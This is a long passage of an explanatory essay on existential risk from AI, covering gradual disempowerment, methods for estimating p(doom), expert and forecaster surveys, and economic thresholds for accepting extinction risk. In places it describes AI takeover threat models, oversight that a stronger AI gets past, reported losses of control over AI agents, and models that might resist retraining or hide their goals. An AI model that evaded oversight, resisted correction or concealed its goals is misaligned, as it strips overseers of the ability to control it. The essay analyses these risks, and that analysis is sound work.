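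If AI does the work more cheaply than people, workers no longer receive most of the income. A firm that insists on human managers loses to one that doesn't. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies no longer depends on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them. These changes reinforce each other, because companies can spend their growing profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues note that brutal regimes have always needed people to farm, fight and keep the accounts, which set some limit on how badly they could treat them. That limit would disappear if AI did this work instead.

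This route doesn't require an AI that turns against people, so it doesn't depend on the third step in the case for a halt. Each AI could do exactly what its owner wanted while owners competed to hand over more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. Irving says in an interview with Tom Reed that once machines can both produce and consume everything, people may not matter economically, and that developers would also have to align AI to preserve people's resources and political influence.

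Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can turn into the second. Suppose people start with all the income in an economy that then grows by 20 percent a year, while their own income grows by 3 percent. After 30 years they are about 2.4 times richer and receive about 1 percent of the total. They could live well if what they need stays cheap. But if demand for land to run machines raises its price as fast as the economy grows, people can afford only about 1 percent as much land as before, and food could become unaffordable.

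This is how gradual disempowerment could end in extinction, and it is the weakest part of the argument. People who own land don't have to sell it, and a government that still answered to voters could reserve enough farmland to feed everyone. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that by then governments might not answer to voters. That is possible, but extinction would then require every state to abandon its people completely, including states whose leaders have families and neighbors. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a contributor who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* nevertheless thinks humanity could go extinct either quickly or by this slower route.

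Jedlička's more basic objection is that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes things worse and leaves out feedback that would slow the process down. Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening, organize and resist, and that the expectation of advanced AI might cause major upheaval before the technology arrived. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to displace those who resist. Who is right probably depends on when people resist, because a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy runs on human labor. Conflict could also make matters worse if governments raced to automate their armies to win it.

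### How much weight disempowerment deserves

The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity is stronger than the argument that it could cause extinction, because nearly every route to extinction also requires a motive to kill people who are no longer a threat, complete indifference to them, or a way to reach the last survivors. If so, much depends on how bad it would be for humanity to survive without control.

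If there is a 30 percent chance that people permanently lose control to AI, and one in ten such losses ends in extinction, then the chance of extinction is 3 percent and the chance of surviving without control is 27 percent. Someone who considers disempowerment one-ninth as bad as extinction would have equal reason to worry about each, while someone who considers it half as bad should worry about disempowerment more than four times as much.

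Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because that is what most people in the debate are arguing about. This avoids confusion, but it can lead people to overlook the likelier outcome, disempowerment without extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki, who use the term more broadly, acknowledge that counting disempowerment as existential involves value judgments about whose influence matters and which kinds.

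Disempowerment doesn't always deserve the same weight as extinction. Extinction would kill everyone alive and could never be undone. People under a benevolent AI might live longer and more happily than we do, and many people today have little say in how their country is run. But a disempowered humanity could be miserable, with no means of changing its situation. It is also hard to establish that disempowerment would be permanent. Empires that seemed permanent have fallen, and survivors would have at least some chance of regaining control, though a much smaller one against an AI that never ages and can watch everyone.

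The distinction between extinction and loss of control affects how far RAND's findings count against a halt. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. RAND's finding that killing everyone would be difficult supports that view only if extinction is the outcome to avoid, because RAND didn't study whether people would keep control. The precautions Vermeer recommends, such as fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance, would help people survive a disaster but would do little for survivors ruled by machines. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

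## How likely extinction is judged to be

The fifth step in the case for a halt is the claim that catastrophe is probable enough to justify drastic measures. People in the field call their estimate of that probability p(doom). Published figures run from nearly zero to 99 percent, partly because people are estimating different things. Some count only the death of everyone within ten years as "doom", while others include any permanent loss of control, however far off.

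One common way to estimate the probability of extinction is to break the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply those chances together. Another is to survey many people and report the spread of their answers.

### Multiplying the steps

The best-known calculation is in Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which first circulated in 2021. It concerns AI that outperforms the best people at important tasks such as science or hacking, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do. Carlsmith estimated the chance of six things by 2070, each assuming the earlier ones had come true. The last two columns below show the overall probability if one estimate changes by 10 percentage points and the others stay the same.

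| Step | Estimate | Total if 10 points higher | Total if 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Versions that don't seek power are much harder to build than attractive versions that do | 40% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
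| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% (at 100%) | 4.6% |

Carlsmith's own figures multiply to about 5 percent:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Changing any one of Carlsmith's estimates makes little difference to the total. But raising them all by 10 points (5 for the last, which can't go above 100) brings the total to 12.7 percent, and lowering them all by 10 points brings it to 1.6 percent. Hardly anyone could defend choosing 65 percent over 75 for any of these steps, so two people who both nearly agree with Carlsmith could reach totals that differ eightfold. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent.

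The calculation is also about existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, guesses that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Replacing the 95 percent in the last row with 25 percent lowers Carlsmith's original total to 1.4 percent.

The usual objection to this method is that it can make the total too low. Multiplying is valid only if each estimate fully takes the earlier steps into account, which is hard to do. Suppose AI is either hard to control or easy to control, and you think these are equally likely. If it is hard, each of four steps toward disaster has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying four of those gives about 6 percent. The right answer is

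½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33 percent

because once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, and you should expect the other steps too.

Good forecasters commit what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. The estimate did not fully account for the fact that success in the early stages would be evidence that he would do well in the later ones.

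One step can also make another less likely. If AI did a trillion dollars of damage, governments would probably become much stricter, and permanent disempowerment might then be harder to bring about than it had looked. The result also depends on what is listed. Someone who lists four separate dangers and gives humanity an 80 percent chance of getting through each ends up with a 59 percent chance of disaster, without making any single pessimistic estimate.

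### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could come through. They find four main ways:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful.
3. Alignment: very powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
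4. Oversight: some AI has destructive goals, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first heads saves everyone. To get the overall probability of destruction, you estimate the chance that each way fails, given that the previous ones have failed, and multiply the four chances.

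They think each has a serious problem. Recursive self-improvement could break through a technical plateau, and millions of AIs no smarter than people might be dangerous even if superintelligence proved impossible. A ban requires agreement among competitors who each gain by continuing to develop AI. Alignment has to succeed despite conflict over resources and people's plans to keep AI under control. Oversight always depends on something fallible, such as a shutdown switch or a tired human supervisor, and it has to keep working as AI gets stronger.

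The table shows totals for several imaginary people, with names slightly changed. The last row isn't in the paper and comes from leaving the ban out of the multiplication.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
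| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.3% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |
| The same, with no ban | 0.1% | 12.5% | 27% | 68.4% | 72.9% |

The pessimist's total is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ only ninefold. Cappelen and colleagues don't say which column is right, but they argue that getting below about 5 percent would take unreasonable confidence. For example, if the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance, extremely powerful AI has a 20 percent chance, and keeping the total under 5 percent requires being more than 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight will work.

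That is less demanding than it sounds, because many engineers think of AI as ordinary software and would say they were 90 percent sure. The argument is much stronger against people who call the risk negligible. To put the risk below 0.1 percent with the same 80 percent for the plateaus, you would have to be more than 99.5 percent sure of alignment or oversight, and nobody has a track record with superintelligence that would justify such confidence.

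The totals also cover a few thousand years, over which small yearly risks add up, and they count near-extinction and a complete loss of personal autonomy as destruction. They should therefore be higher than an estimate of extinction within a decade.

Correlated steps are still a problem when the question is about survival. In one of the paper's examples, an AI in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because this oversight works, nobody is alarmed and nobody bans further research. In 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

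### Estimates that already include a halt

A ban is one of the four ways to survive, so anyone who expects one will put the overall chance of destruction lower. For one such person, the chance is 48 percent overall but 68 percent if there is no ban. Only the 68 percent figure is relevant to deciding whether to have a ban, because the 48 percent figure already includes the chance that one happens.

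In general, if *h* is the chance of a halt,

p(doom) = *h* × P(doom if there is a halt) + (1 − *h*) × P(doom if there isn't)

Two people can give the same p(doom) in a survey and still disagree about how much a halt would reduce the risk. For example, Ana and Ben might both answer 13 percent. Ana thinks a halt has a 60 percent chance of happening, and that the risk is 2 percent with a halt and 30 percent without. Ben thinks there will be no halt, and that the risk without one is 13 percent. Ana therefore believes a halt would cut the risk by 28 percentage points, while on Ben's view it could cut the risk by at most 13.

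Someone who puts p(doom) at only 2 percent may be assuming that governments will step in, in which case the estimate is a bad argument against halting development. If governments relied on it to do nothing, it would no longer hold. Similarly, a doctor might put a patient's chance of death at 2 percent because she expects the patient to take the prescribed medicine, and that figure is no reason to skip the medicine.

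"If anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, is a conditional claim. Someone could believe it and still have a low p(doom) because they expect nobody to build superhuman AI. Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate is unconditional, so it averages over everything people might do about AI by 2070, including stopping its development.

Conditional estimates, such as the chance of extinction if governments never halt AI, also need care. Governments might never halt AI because it turned out to be safer than expected, or because they couldn't cooperate on anything. The first reason would make a world without a halt look safer and the second would make it look more dangerous, but neither difference would be caused by the decision itself. For policy, the useful question is what would happen if we decided not to halt, with everything else as it is now. Cappelen and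 colleagues suggest in a footnote that the chance of doom given a particular strategy may be more relevant to choosing one than the overall chance, but hardly any surveys collect estimates of it.

### What AI researchers answer

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The survey, conducted in October 2023, was the third of its kind by AI Impacts. They asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is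 much higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

The wording of the question affected the answers. Another group of researchers in the same survey estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 percent, double the 5 percent for the broader question, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome and so can't be more likely than the outcome as a whole. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but if a few words can double the median, the difference between 5 and 10 percent deserves little weight.

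Some researchers objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the point of view of people worried about existential risk (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Scientific American). About 20,000 researchers received invitations, and around one in seven answered. If many others refused for Dietterich's reason, the published figures are too high. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that participants were unrepresentative, but the opinions of people who don't answer are hard to check.

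Without mentioning extinction, researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk was the concern in 3.4 percent of the 3,718 answers they sorted. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Alignment and control accounted for another 4 percent and disempowerment for 1 percent, so the share is at most 8.4 percent with these included.

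Karanam concludes that AI researchers are mostly not worried about extinction. The survey does show that few of them rank it as their top worry, but they don't necessarily think it improbable. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance could easily worry more about fraud that is happening now. People also tend to worry about what they have seen, and most of the answers date from a time when AI could do less. Tech Brew (2025) notes that the fieldwork took place in summer 2024, before companies released models that reason at length before answering. At the time, 54 percent of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9 percent thought the reverse.

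Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey from autumn 2026 favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy preference can't be turned into a probability of extinction, since a researcher might want a slowdown because of a 1 percent chance of extinction or out of concern about jobs.

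*AI and the Future of National Security*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey that compared people's estimates of risk with the risk they would accept. Some 61 percent of the 111 national security experts surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI, according to the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. The survey closed before the summer's incidents in which developers lost control of AI agents. "Catastrophe" here need not mean extinction, but the result is striking because these experts have professional reasons to want their country ahead.

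### Forecasters and specialists

Few AI researchers have practice in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament that brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The 169 participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, tried to persuade one another, and then revised their numbers. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

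The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' record may be a weak guide to which group is right, because they earned it on questions that were resolved within a year or two and usually had plenty of precedents. The specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried about the danger.

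The institute ran a smaller follow-up project in 2023, in which people very concerned about AI and people skeptical of the danger spent weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent, almost as far apart as at the start. Their figures for extremely bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at about 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. The skeptics mostly expected powerful AI to arrive later, giving people more time to adapt.

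The speed of progress therefore matters, and in 2025 the institute could check some of the 2022 forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent, but AI achieved it in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had come due. If skepticism about extinction by 2100 rests largely on expecting slow progress, it should be weaker now than it was in 2022.

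### The people closest to the problem

The highest group estimates come from people who work on preventing catastrophe. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting of leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. Nine people answered 70 percent or more.

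A conference on existential risk attracts people who think the risk is large, so their estimates don't represent expert opinion in general. The attendees also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10 percent but thought disempowerment much more likely. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences continued to shape the future after present-day humans were gone. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, separately puts AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying Shlegeris's 35 percent by Greenblatt's one-in-four chance of extinction after a takeover gives a chance of extinction of about 9 percent.

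Individual estimates became news in the autumn of 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. They are easier to compare when each is listed with the event and deadline the person named.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | none stated |
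| Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none stated |
| Nikola Jurkovic, METR | about 50% | humanity is destroyed or disempowered | end of 2030 |

Hubinger leads the alignment science team at Anthropic. In the post where he gave his figure, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving and Jurkovic give the same number but are estimating very different things. Jurkovic's event includes disempowerment, which makes it more likely than extinction alone, but it would have to happen within the next four years.

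Jurkovic is also the only one of the four who states his assumption about policy. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as giving his figure "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown", so people arguing for a slowdown can use it directly. The other three might give higher figures if they assumed that nobody would stop. Jurkovic has acknowledged that he sees more risk than many of his peers.

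Some insiders decline to give a number. Alex Turner, who worked on the theorems about power-seeking and left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, but he put no probability on it in that post. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, though he could see many ways for things to go badly. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, made a conditional prediction instead. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without more robust alignment, and that then "most people could die". This prediction is more useful to a government than a percentage alone, because it identifies what would have to change.

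Older figures are often even vaguer. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. That phrase could cover extinction, dictatorship or a very bad depression.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool without goals of its own that people can always turn off, and the other saw it as an agent that will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The first group wanted AGI sooner and knew less about AI safety research. Of all the respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Even so, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

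Field infers that better explanations of the basic ideas would help. They might, but the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program where Field did the work. The concerned experts were also slightly less familiar with machine learning engineering, so each group could say the other knew less about part of the subject.

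*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk seldom disagreed about values or present facts, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main source of their dispute. Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk is close to zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can currently do. They disagree about how quickly more capable AI will arrive and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects defensive AI to keep up with hostile AI, as spam filters keep up with spam, whereas Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing enormously complicated software with no bugs.

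This is mildly encouraging, because evidence can settle disagreements about causes and forecasts but not disagreements about values. But there might be no evidence about whether humanity could recover from a superintelligence's failure until such a failure happens.

Asking language models doesn't help much either. In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than human researchers' answers. In 88 percent of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive, but newer models did not give higher figures than older ones.

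Agreement among the models shouldn't be counted as 241 independent pieces of evidence, because they learned from much the same text, including the published estimates. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that the models may give people a false impression of consensus. People also copy one another. Hinton has been repeating 10 percent, a round number, for years, and several of the estimates from autumn 2026 begin with it. Agreement on 10 percent would be stronger evidence if the people who gave it had worked it out separately.

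### A probability without a precedent

A p(doom) is a degree of belief. Someone whose p(doom) is 10 percent is about as confident in doom as in drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. A 10 percent chance of rain means that it rains on about one in ten similar days, but no one can calculate such a frequency for doom, because there are no past arrivals of superintelligence to count and the extinctions of other species are not similar enough to use instead.

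Degrees of belief can be sensible or silly, but this one is unusually hard to check. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Survival wouldn't prove the pessimists wrong either. Suppose you are evenly split between thinking that the risk over the next decade is 10 percent and thinking that it is 1 percent. If humanity is still here in ten years, your confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50 percent to

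0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 48 percent

A decade without extinction would count more against an estimate of 50 percent than against a lower one, but it wouldn't be strong evidence against either. Intermediate predictions are better tests, such as whether models resist retraining or whether developers can detect when a model hides its goals. People with different estimates of extinction risk should expect different results on these tests, and the results would arrive before any extinction.

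Two people can also give the same figure with very different evidence behind it. Axios points out that inside an AI company, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas the public hears it as they would an engineer's warning that a plane has a one in ten chance of crashing. An AI researcher's figure could double or halve after a good argument or a week of bad news, while more thought would hardly change the engineer's, because it would come from tests and past crashes.

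If an estimate of extinction risk reflects ignorance, that is a reason not to argue over whether it should be 8 or 12 percent, but it doesn't make the danger smaller. If an engineer put the chance of a crash at 10 percent because he had no idea whether a new plane was safe, passengers would still be right to stay on the ground until somebody had tested it. Ignorance does make research more valuable, because research could change the estimate in either direction.

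The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be (*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, 2026). He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, this would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation works whether the chance of extinction is 5 percent or 30, but it requires an estimate of how much the work would lower that chance. Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 points in a number that one well-informed person can put at 1 percent and another at 50.

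## How high the risk must be to justify never building it

Whether a 10 percent chance of extinction is reason enough to stop depends on what people would give up by stopping. The fifth step in the case for a halt therefore needs a threshold for the risk as well as an estimate of it. Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. In reality people could also wait until it was safer, but leaving that option out means that only the size of the risk and the size of the benefit matter.

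### Russian roulette or surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient today, but without it the disease eventually will. He argues that humanity has no safe option either, since about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine changes drastically. He is replying to opponents of superintelligence, who sometimes compare building it to playing Russian roulette, where it would be absurd to accept a one in six chance of death because anyone who refuses to play goes home unharmed.

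Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway, and asks whether launching would lengthen their lives on average. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person about 40 more years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

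(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Even a 90 percent chance of extinction would be acceptable, because a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 140 years on average.

The general formula is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is that risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life in these two cases is *q*₀ and *q*₁. If the yearly risk of death stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so the formula compares the length and quality of life in the two cases. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction, calculated from the formula, for several combinations of these values.

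| Years left after success | Life half as good as now | Life as good as now | Life twice as good as now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| 100 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 60 | never worth launching | 33% | 67% |

If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve them, the limit is 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on superintelligence nearly abolishing death from aging and disease, which Bostrom thinks it could do.

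Bostrom counts only extinction in *x*. He notes that the acceptable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be even higher, since some people might survive one. But survivors could be miserable, and the formula works only if life after the launch is worth living. Some readers on the forum LessWrong raised the possibility of lasting servitude, which they considered worse than death. Suppose people could end up with 1,400 years that are as bad as 1,400 years of success would be good. Launching then raises the expected value of their lives only if success is at least 3 percentage points more likely than misery, however small the risk of extinction. If disempowerment would be miserable, it could therefore be a stronger reason than extinction not to launch.

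### How far the threshold can move

The 97 percent limit assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, which suggests that they value additional years less as they have more of them. One way to represent this is to let the value of *n* years be *n* to the power 1 − γ. If γ is zero, every year counts equally, and a higher γ makes extra years count for less. The limit then becomes

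1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ)

Bostrom mainly uses γ = 0.26, a value he takes from research in health economics. With the 40 and 1,400 years from his simplest model, this gives a limit of about 93 percent. At γ = 0.9 the limit would be only 30 percent, and it approaches zero as γ approaches 1. These limits are calculated from the formula above and do not appear in Bostrom's paper. The estimates he cites put γ between 0.15 and 0.35, so a value of 0.9 would mean much more caution than researchers have found. But those estimates are based on ordinary lifespans and may not apply to how people would value a thousand extra years.

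Impatience has a larger effect within the range Bostrom considers. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as one today. Adding this discount to the simplest model lowers the limit from 97 to 44 percent. With all three of Bostrom's middle settings (a 3 percent discount, γ = 0.26, and life after success twice as good as now), the limit is about 61 percent.

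The model also assumes that people will have only 40 years left if they never launch superintelligence. One forum critic asked why Bostrom hadn't estimated the chance that biotechnology would greatly extend lives without it. If biotechnology had a 30 percent chance of giving people the full 1,400 years, life expectancy without a launch would be 448 years and the limit would fall to 68 percent. In reply to a similar suggestion, Bostrom said that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but that progress has been slow.

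Most of these limits are still far above the 5 to 10 percent chance that AI researchers typically give to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. On a person-affecting view, then, never building superintelligence is hard to justify if it would give people many more healthy years, but much easier to justify if it would mainly make them richer.

### What economists would risk for growth

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), starts with a model in which AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but doesn't lengthen lives. Each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, a figure Jones made up to illustrate the tradeoff.

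To compare wealth with survival, he needs a value for a year of life. Standard American figures put it at about $250,000, roughly six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, while an extra year of AI-driven growth adds 10 percent, so people should keep using the AI. But as they get richer, additional money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the risk cancels out the gain from growth, and they should stop.

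How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones also calls this γ, but his γ applies to consumption, whereas Bostrom's applies to years of life. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, after which they would be 55 times richer and would have taken a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is as bad from the start as losing 12 percent of consumption. That outweighs the benefit of growth, so people should never use the AI, whether γ is 1 or 2.

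The results for γ = 1 and γ = 2 differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. In Jones's model with γ = 2, if a year of life today is worth 6 units of well-being, a year with infinite wealth is worth only 7. Even a launch that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would therefore justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction (about 14 percent).

Jones finds that people may reasonably accept a much larger risk of extinction if AI also reduces ordinary deaths, since someone who already has everything money can buy still gains from living longer. This explains much of the gap between Jones's 4 percent and Bostrom's 97 percent. People who disagree about the threshold may therefore be disagreeing about whether superintelligence could cure aging.

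In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also weigh faster growth against extinction. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing on everyone's behalf. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. If a well-aligned AI takes over, consumption grows much faster, and if the AI is misaligned, everyone dies immediately. The table gives their results for 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate. Their θ works like Jones's γ, so a higher θ means extra wealth loses its value more quickly. The last column covers a different case, in which extinction is certain but comes later.

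| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Soonest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner consider a value of 1.5 realistic and conclude that the planner should avoid this kind of AI unless it is almost completely safe. Nearly every published estimate of the risk is above 0.28 percent, so their conclusion would be a strong argument for never building it.

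But the 0.28 percent depends heavily on how they measure consumption. They express it as a multiple of a subsistence level at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, as if a person could subsist on about a dollar a year. This puts people so close to the ceiling on well-being that more wealth can hardly help them. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With Jones's value of life and θ still at 1.5, the same equations give a limit of about 16 percent. That limit is consistent with their argument that wealth alone can't justify a large risk of extinction, but not with their argument that even a 1 percent risk is too high.

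People can also spend money on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. If spending a whole year's output would remove half of that reducible risk, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

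This result doesn't depend on valuing future generations, and it holds even if a 1 percent risk is far too small to justify never building superintelligence. But the best amount to spend can be zero if the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Placing a high value on life therefore doesn't justify every safety program, since some might not work.

### People who would never be born

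The calculations so far have counted either people alive today or a population whose size AI doesn't change, which leaves out most of the people who might live if humanity survives. Including them requires deciding whether it is bad that someone never comes to exist.

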